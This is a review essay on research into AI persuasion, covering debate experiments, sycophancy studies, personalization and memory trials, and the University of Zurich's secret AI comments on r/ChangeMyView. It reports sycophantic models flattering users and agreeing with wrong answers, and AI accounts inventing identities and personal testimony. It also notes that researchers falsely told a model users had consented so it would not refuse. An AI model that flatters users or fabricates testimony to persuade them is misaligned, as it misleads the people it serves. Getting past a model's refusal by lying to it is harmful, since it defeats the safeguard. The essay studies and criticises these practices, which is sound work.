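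Lin and colleagues found larger effects than experiments on political advertising usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But they took the advertising figures from earlier research, so differences in participants or methods could explain some of the gap. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) but evidently could still be persuaded.

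### Whether AI wins by understanding the listener

A good human persuader might work out what Daniel wants and knows, then choose what to tell him. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, can use theory of mind to plan what to say.

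In the game, a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A over B and C. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, how fast it develops and public trust in it, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and the target is missing four. At first, the target prefers C. Learning two of the missing facts would make the target prefer A, but learning all four would make it prefer B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and withhold others.

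In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask. Moore and colleagues then used three kinds of target in turn:

1. a program that answers questions honestly, volunteers nothing and always chooses the best proposal for its assigned values, given the facts it has
2. people who receive assigned values and earn a bonus for choosing well by them
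3. people who choose according to their own values

The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Human, hidden | o3, hidden | Human, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Humans did much better than o3 against the program when they had to discover the target's preferences, and o3 did no better than chance. Humans asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3, often including facts that made B look better. When o3 could see the preferences from the start, it easily beat the humans.

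The human persuaders lost their advantage over o3 when the target was a person instead of the program. o3 did slightly but not significantly better than the humans in the hidden version, and significantly better in the revealed version. When people chose by their own values and o3 had to discover those values, it asked an average of only 0.6 questions per game and disclosed about five facts. Across both versions, o3 persuaded 66% of these people, but the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 12% of games.

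People are easier to persuade because they volunteer what they care about, may go along with the persuader when two proposals seem equally good, and can change their minds about what matters. Only the first of these helps a persuader understand the target. The people with assigned values almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

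These results show that o3 could persuade people without planning well around their hidden preferences, but not that understanding the listener is useless. In the third experiment, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it could see the target's survey answers, a far larger gain than chatbots get from knowing someone's age or party. The answers showed exactly which consequences the person wanted, so seeing them was much closer to knowing which premises Daniel accepts.

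However, that comparison includes only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games. The researchers excluded more than half the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the survey answers. The gain was no longer significant when they relaxed this rule. Newer models may also be better at asking questions.

Open-ended conversations show a similar difference in style. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which human persuaders were better than GPT-4 at asking about the participant, but GPT-4 was more persuasive. It wrote four sentences for every one by a human, agreed with people more often and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands.

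### Facts, conviction and arguing back

The best-supported explanation for AI's lead is that it provides more information. In the expert experiments, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and about 12 when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the AI's lead shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

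They suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better: each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong, or a listener may be more likely to come across the argument that suits him best. If the third is right, a chatbot could present an argument that suits a listener without knowing anything about him.

Besides changing the number of facts, limiting the AI's replies made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, although their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by more. Chen and colleagues give another reason for caution, since a prompt to use information made no overall difference in their experiments and cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations with more explicit sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Advice to take action, such as calling a representative, was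 most strongly associated with changes of opinion, but a chatbot may give such advice mainly to people who already seem to agree.

AI may also sound more certain. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than human persuaders did, and this accounted for roughly a fifth of its persuasive advantage. DeepSeek used such words even more often but was less persuasive. In the expert experiments, the AI used them less often than the humans did and was still more persuasive. Confident language may help in a trivia quiz, where people have few other clues, but it doesn't explain AI's advantage in general.

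Another explanation is that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's view, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it. This fits the earlier evidence that people persuade themselves by producing arguments, since people who argue back less produce fewer arguments for their own view.

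Tomaino's finding might explain a little of the AI's lead over experts, even though nobody told those participants whom they were talking to. They could have guessed that it was an AI from a 294-word reply that arrived in less than a second. Limiting the AI's speed and length made it seem more human and less persuasive. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the number of facts and the label independently.

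People may also prefer AI's manner. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, asked crowdworkers to compare AI replies with human comments that had actually changed someone's mind in an online forum. In 83% of cases, the workers thought the AI reply was more likely to change the original poster's view. Nearly all the AI replies contained expressions of trust, which were rare in the successful human comments. But the original posters never saw the AI replies, so we don't know whether those replies would have changed their minds.

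### Whether evidence-led persuasion is good news

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford (2025) argues that AI persuades the way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and has no magic words that can change a person's mind. Most of the persuasive effect comes from relevant facts, and psychological techniques and personal data add less. Stafford welcomes this evidence as a sign that people are fairly rational. He also expects people to hear from the other side and to stop trusting models that lie to them.

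Stafford was right that voters who change their minds after hearing reasons are behaving better than voters who respond to flattery or a shared football team. But Stafford also thought AI would matter because it could hold ordinary conversations on a huge scale, rather than because it would be superhumanly persuasive. The experiments with champion debaters have since shown that AI can beat experts in text conversations, though mainly by writing more and faster.

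The main objection is that evidence can persuade people without being true. In the expert experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle argues that the better argument can win only if people have reliable information about many positions. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn, in a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, that even when models are told to be truthful, gaps in their knowledge can spread inaccuracies unevenly.

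A chatbot can also mislead people with true facts by presenting only those that favour one side. Suppose there are ten independent facts in favour of the speed limit and ten equally strong ones against it. Daniel starts at even odds that the limit is worthwhile, and each fact doubles or halves those odds. All twenty would leave him at even odds, but the ten favourable ones alone would take him to about 1,000 to 1. He would be badly wrong despite responding rationally to each fact, unless he allowed for the chatbot's having chosen them. Hearing the other side would correct this, but he may not hear it.

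Stafford accepts that persuasive models can be careless about accuracy, and compares this to the philosophical idea of bullshit, speech meant to sound right whether or not it is true. He still expects trust to fall if models keep misleading people. The quiz experiment gives this some support. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because of questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After people confidently resisted one of these attempts, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before.

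But people can learn this way only if they notice the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five difficult questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

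The two experiments may disagree because their questions differed in difficulty. People taking Liu and colleagues' quiz alone got 70% right, so they could catch many of Claude's false answers. Jones and colleagues chose questions that students had answered correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Political claims also vary in how easily people can check them. Daniel would soon notice if a chatbot got the name of his street wrong, but he has no easy way to check what it tells him about accident rates in other towns.

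## Experiments with AI that agrees with, remembers or adapts to the user

Most of the chatbots described so far had instructions to change somebody's mind. An ordinary assistant usually has none, but it can still influence Daniel. If he says that the traffic on his street comes from drivers avoiding the lights and the assistant agrees, he may become surer of it. He may also start to trust the assistant if it is friendly and seems to share his views, since people tend to trust speakers they like or resemble. That trust could make him more willing to accept whatever it tells him next.

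Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of merit. It can mislead even someone who doesn't care about flattery. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a person who follows Bayes' theorem but wrongly assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the evidence, when the chatbot actually picks examples that fit whatever the person has just said.

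Suppose 100 neighbours think the traffic is equally likely to come from drivers avoiding the lights or from residents' own cars. Half of them suggest the first explanation to a chatbot, and half suggest the second. The chatbot gives each neighbour five facts, each twice as likely to turn up if that neighbour's explanation is right. Five doublings take even odds to 32 to 1, so everyone ends up 97% sure of the explanation they suggested. The average belief in each explanation is still 50% because the two groups moved equally far in opposite directions, but half the neighbours are now 97% sure of something false.

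Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and saw a new sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" can't tell from 8-10-12 whether the guess is right, because that sequence fits both the guess and the real rule. Seeing 2-8-14 would prove the guess wrong.

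| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that confirmed the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. Its result differed from that of the random sequences by 23.6 percentage points (interval 13.2 to 34.0), while most of the differences among the other chatbots could be due to chance. Few people have strong feelings about a number puzzle, so a wish to defend their beliefs probably doesn't explain the results.

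### How training on approval produces sycophancy

During post-training, developers often reward replies that human raters prefer. People tend to prefer replies that take their side, so a model trained this way can learn to agree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that criticised them.

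Raters may reward agreement even if they aren't vain. Suppose a rater is right about 80% of the things he tells the model. Agreeing with him will then be accurate 80% of the time, which makes it an easy substitute for checking. When he is wrong, he doesn't know it, and he may reward agreement then too. OpenAI has acknowledged that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

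Other models are sycophantic too. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Wang and colleagues in which users stated a wrong answer as their own opinion. Models from seven families agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average, and the least sycophantic family did so 46.6% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues studied advice rather than facts. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Across all the study's tests, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but that comparison excludes replies that didn't explicitly take a side. On general advice questions, the typical model took a side in only 885 of 3,027 replies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

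### Agreement compared with criticism

In two experiments, Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

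The table shows how far people who received agreement differed from those who received criticism, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

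People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after agreement. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a human had written the reply changed how far people thought they were in the right.

These are large effects, but the experiments did not include a neutral reply for comparison. Suppose people would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 without any advice. A one-point gap could mean that agreement raised them to 6, or that it left them at 5 while criticism lowered them to 4. In the second case, the critical chatbot would have persuaded people that they were partly at fault, and the agreeable one would not have strengthened their views. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

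*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed made them less so. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The effect on extremity and certainty came from the one-sided selection of facts, and validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Batista and Griffiths's account would predict this result, which also fits the evidence that facts account for much of the effect when chatbots are used to change people's minds.

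But a sycophantic assistant doesn't always strengthen the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The model flattered them and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do, yet on average its advice moved them away from that choice. Most experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite.

This may be because people already know the arguments on their own side. If an assistant gives Daniel six reasons for his view and two against it, but he had already thought of all six, only the two against it are new to him. He should then become less sure if he updates on new information. The neighbours in the earlier example became more confident because every fact was new and supported their idea.

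### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 American adults, who either discussed personal problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o or were in a control group without AI. One version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives, and a third challenged the user. For the neutral version, the researchers had a second model remove any validating language from the replies. Topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

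People who had talked with the sycophantic AI were more certain of their views afterward than those whose AI had challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those who had talked with the neutral AI. Their certainty also didn't grow over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the effect of criticism.

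The evidence on certainty is mixed, however. In another of the studies, 391 people had one conversation each, and those with the sycophantic AI rated it higher for confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic AI were also more inclined to act on its advice than those with the neutral one. That advice may often have been to do what they already wanted, so their willingness to follow it is weak evidence that the AI could have talked them into something else.

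The sycophantic AI made people feel more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Its users still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral AI. Users of the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

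In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Warmth and familiar examples

An assistant can also be friendly, or relate its explanations to the user's life, without agreeing with anything the user says. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested both in an experiment with 407 people in Britain. Participants read that experts recommended setting aside a risk budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered the same questions again.

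The counterarguments were the same for everyone. The warm assistant added emojis and praise such as "Great question". The contextualized assistant explained the arguments using analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. For example, a plumber might read about the barrier's sensors in terms of water pressure in pipes. Some participants got both additions and some got neither.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth and contextualization on their own each made it about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. Together they made it 3.6 points less effective, which was not a significant difference. The combination may have reduced persuasion less because a reference to someone's job seems odd from an impersonal assistant and more natural from a chatty one, but Yazan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The analogies also made the answers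 about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget.

Neither addition significantly changed how competent people thought the assistant was or how comfortable they felt relying on it. Their actual reliance, measured by their decisions, didn't change detectably either. In all four groups, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. A change of a few points in confidence may be too small to reverse a yes-or-no decision. The study could also have been too small to detect smaller effects on trust.

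The contextualized assistant is a weak test of fitting an argument to a listener's beliefs, because an analogy with plumbing doesn't make a claim follow from anything the plumber believes about floods. The warm assistant praised people's questions but never endorsed their opinions, so the results don't rule out an effect of agreement on trust. They show that friendly language and familiar examples can make an argument less persuasive.

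### Memory, personal profiles and repeated use

Google DeepMind ran a five-day trial of personalization, which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Tailored to you*. Every day, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. For one group, the chatbot had no personal information. For another, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, personality and interests.

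Participants noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on how they saw the chatbot. Closeness to it averaged about 4.2 points in all three groups and rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 over the five days. People also found it more competent and useful over time, whether or not it had any information about them. Repeated use therefore changed their views more than personalization did.

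Using the chatbot may not have caused the increase. The researchers randomly assigned people to a type of personalization, but everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of repeated use from the effect of answering the same questions five times. The researchers also analysed only people who finished all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

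Some outcomes did differ between the groups:

- **Taking advice.** After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to follow its advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the profile group. The estimates imply that by the fifth session these gaps had shrunk to about 0.26 and 0.19.
- **Accepting suggestions.** In a final task, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. The memory group accepted more of its plausible suggestions than the group without personalization did, but no more of its impossible ones.
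- **Sharing information.** The number of personal details people revealed rose faster in the memory group, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate.
- **Asking other people.** The profile group ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalization. The memory group did not.

The drop in willingness to take advice is odd because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalize replies may have caused the drop. The differences in accepted suggestions and shared details are less certain because they came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests.

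The trial did not test persuasion towards an assigned position. People can follow more of a chatbot's advice because the advice is better or because it suits what they already want. The political experiments are better evidence on whether personalization helps change people's minds. They were much larger, and personalization added only about half a point.

### Adapting to the body

A chatbot could also respond to signs of what the listener is feeling. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. In two of each person's four conversations, the chatbot received these readings, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning them. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

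Before they knew, participants rated the conversations with sensing 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 without it (a difference of 1.42, interval 0.66 to 2.17). Sensing had a smaller effect on their attitudes, moving them 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale across all conversations (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved at least one point towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

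Once participants knew about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points, but its effect on attitudes showed no clear change. People may judge a chatbot more harshly once they know its methods and still be influenced by it. But everyone learned about the sensing at the same point in the session, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings, and a study of 24 people could easily miss a change in the effect on attitudes.

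It is also unclear whether the readings themselves helped. The chatbot received them together with the instruction to adapt, and it asked fewer questions when it had them. With sensing, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without. It may have been more persuasive just because it asserted more. Adding a group whose chatbot got the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate would show whether the person's own signals matter.

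### Entrenchment and trust in new claims

To show that an AI has entrenched a belief, researchers need to compare its effect with that of a neutral AI, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Even then, confidence ratings may miss part of the effect. If Daniel is already 95% sure about the drivers, an agreeable assistant can hardly make him surer, but it might make him harder to persuade later. Researchers could test this by giving people a good counterargument after the conversation and comparing how much each group changes its mind.

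Cheng and colleagues found that agreement raised trust in the AI by 6% to 9% and willingness to use it again by 13%, but they did not then have it argue for something new, so the results do not show that trust carries over to new claims. In the same research, people trusted replies less when the label said an AI had written them, yet those replies affected their judgement just as much. An increase in trust may therefore not produce a matching increase in persuasion.

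The closest test is *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Participants received information that favoured or opposed this little-known system, in either a neutral or a sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Because the flattery came with the information, the experiment does not show that an assistant can earn trust by agreeing with people about one thing and then use that trust to persuade them of another.

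None of these experiments directly tested whether the trust an assistant gains by agreeing with people carries over to new claims, so this is still unknown. A direct test would have some people talk for several weeks with an assistant that agrees with them and others with a neutral one. Both assistants would then make the same argument for a claim that the listeners had no view on or opposed. The trust may not last long after an unwelcome claim, since people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues quickly judged a chatbot that disagreed with them to be biased.

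## Evidence from online debates and everyday chatbot use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers recruited people and chose what they would discuss. Outside a study, people decide whether to discuss a topic, whom to listen to and when to stop. Observing them shows how persuasion works under those conditions, but causes are harder to identify. If Daniel changes his mind after a polite reply and another man keeps his view after a rude one, politeness may have made the difference, or Daniel may have sounded more reasonable from the start and so received a politer reply.

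### Debates on r/ChangeMyView

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the opinion. Posters award a "delta" (Δ) to comments that make them reconsider, which creates a public record of the comments people said had changed their minds.

Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 of these debates, with 293,297 comments, to see whether concessions and empathy are associated with changes of mind, as their formal model suggests. They used a language model to label replies for ten strategies, then estimated how each strategy related to receiving a delta. A positive coefficient in the table means a delta was more likely.

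| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

The other five strategies, including citing sources and appealing to emotion, had no significant association with deltas. Freeborn and colleagues also write that attacks on credibility reduce the chance of success, but they had no separate category for them. They counted questioning someone's authority as a challenge to arguments, and personal attacks as emotional appeals. Their results are therefore better evidence about direct refutation than about attacks on credibility.

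Replies that concede something could earn more deltas even if conceding persuades nobody. Suppose 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn people post opinions. The open-minded ones award a delta 30% of the time and the stubborn ones 5% of the time, whatever the reply says. If commenters concede something to 60 of the open-minded posters and 20 of the stubborn ones, 24% of the replies with a concession will earn a delta, compared with 13% of the others. Commenters can also concede after the poster has changed their mind, because people become more generous once an opponent starts to agree with them.

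The analysis did include a forecast of each debate's outcome, which might have corrected for how open-minded the poster was. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, predicted from part of the debate whether a delta would follow. Even after the researchers adjusted them, these forecasts were slightly worse than predicting the average rate every time, so they can't have separated open-minded posters from stubborn ones very well.

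The forum also attracts unusual people, since most people don't publish their opinions and ask strangers to argue against them. A delta records only what the poster was willing to admit, and some posters may award one for a clever argument without changing their minds.

The small negative coefficient for logic and evidence seems to conflict with the experiments in which chatbots that gave more facts were more persuasive. Those experiments are better evidence about the effect of facts because researchers randomly assigned the chatbots' instructions. Freeborn and colleagues also warn that their "logic and evidence" label may include replies that mention evidence without using it well.

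### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. They randomly assigned posts to different kinds of comment, so they could compare the kinds without worrying that each had attracted different posters. Their anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions:

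- **Generic.** The AI received only the post.
- **Personalized.** The AI also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned.** The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

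In the generic and personalized conditions, replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply went up after a delay of 10 minutes to 3 hours so that it wouldn't seem suspiciously fast.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that nobody later deleted. The table shows how often each kind of comment earned a delta.

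| Comment | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

#### How far AI outperformed people

The human figure covers all direct replies to posts, including careless ones, so it is easy to beat. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year and earned at least 30 deltas before that. The personalized comments had a higher success rate than 98% of these experts, and the generic comments had a higher rate than 96%. This comparison is much stronger evidence, although the experts chose which posts to answer and the AI did not.

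Discarding the deleted posts could have inflated the AI's results if people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts. The three AI conditions together received about 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts would have produced one, the success rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate.

Some of the AI's success may have come from lying about who it was. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or background, in 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. An AI has no such experience, so it invented testimony that readers might reasonably have treated as evidence.

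The same labels suggest that disagreement may not put people off. About 93% of the AI comments disagreed with the poster or corrected something, yet the AI comments did far better than the average human comment. But 73% of them conceded a point or partly agreed, so at least 66% did both. Refutation may work well enough when the writer also concedes something. Jaidka and Ahmed could not compare the conditions because the released comments don't show which condition each belonged to.

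#### Personal fit and group style

Personalized comments succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often than generic ones. If the three conditions had about the same number of posts, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly −7 to +9.5 points, so personalization could have substantially raised or lowered the success rate.

The comparison also tests only one kind of fit, which is tailoring to guessed personal traits. The "generic" AI also received the poster's own explanation of the opinion, which often contains the beliefs behind it. If Daniel had posted about the speed limit, both versions would have had the detail about the drivers avoiding the lights. The personalized version would have added a guess at his age and politics, and the earlier experiments give little reason to expect that to help much.

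The community-aligned comments, which were meant to sound like the forum, did about half as well as the generic ones. Imitating a group's style may be a poor substitute for a good argument, but the gap could also come from the models used. In the other conditions, the tournament candidates came from three models, while every community-aligned candidate came from one fine-tuned model. A fairer test would use the same models for both styles.

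### Consent and the outcome of the experiment

The people who received these comments had not agreed to take part in research and did not know that an AI had written them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April.

The invented identities caused particular anger. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, worried that members would lose their trust that they were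 talking to people, which the forum depends on.

In the prompt for guessing personal details, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that the model wouldn't refuse. 404 Media published the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended their work. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that posters had asked for arguments against their views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They also argued that society needed to know how persuasive AI is in real conditions. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes their reply to the moderators, in which they said the benefits "substantially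 outweigh" the risks.

The argument about disclosure has some force, because people might respond differently to a comment labelled as AI. But the researchers could still have asked the moderators first. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. The moderators might well have refused this particular design, but that doesn't justify not asking them. Users who invite strangers to argue with them also haven't agreed to be told a made-up story about rape. The researchers could have banned false identities and still tested the AI's arguments, and their results would have been easier to interpret.

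The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, given the study's insights and what it considered minimal risks, but the researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance.

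### Persuasive techniques in ordinary chatbot replies

The Zurich accounts were meant to win arguments, but most people who use a chatbot just want information or advice. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how often chatbots use persuasive techniques in such conversations without being told to.

One study turned 40 Reddit posts about education, mental health, marketing and politics into short questions. A language model played a user who asked the question and reacted in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for more facts. Five models answered these simulated users, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to be persuasive, producing 6,000 conversations. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each reply, including its own, with up to three techniques from a list of 40. It also labelled popular human comments on the original posts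 in the same way.

When chatbots were given ordinary instructions, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies (99.96%) contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of the human comments. The table shows how often three of the techniques appeared.

| Technique | Chatbot, ordinary instructions | Chatbot, told to persuade | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing | 34% | 53% | 5% |
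| Encouraging reflection | 21% | 4% | 3% |

People appealed to negative emotions or told stories from their own lives more often than the chatbots did. The chatbots' techniques varied with the topic. They offered encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. The simulated user's style made much less difference, and argumentative and emotional users received fairly similar mixtures of techniques.

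The finding that persuasion is nearly universal depends on a very broad definition. In an example given to the labelling model, an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings counts as a logical appeal. By that standard, it is hard to answer a question helpfully without persuading. The labels were also unreliable, since human annotators agreed with only 58% of the techniques the model identified in chatbot replies.

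More importantly, the study had no human listeners, so it can't show that any beliefs changed. Poungpeth and colleagues say that a message containing a technique need not be persuasive. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues support this, because chatbots that used more manipulative cues were not consistently more successful. To find out whether ordinary replies persuade, researchers would have to measure real users' beliefs before and after reading them.

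### Why persuasive ability may not become influence

A chatbot can be very persuasive in an experiment and still change few minds outside it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

#### Getting people's attention

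Political campaigns have begun using chatbots to talk with voters by text. One firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 US midterm elections, which led to more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or about one for every 86 messages (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Even if one conversation in ten changed somebody's vote, which would be a remarkably high rate, the messages would have changed about 3,500 votes. The people who replied may also have been unusually interested in politics or already on the candidate's side.

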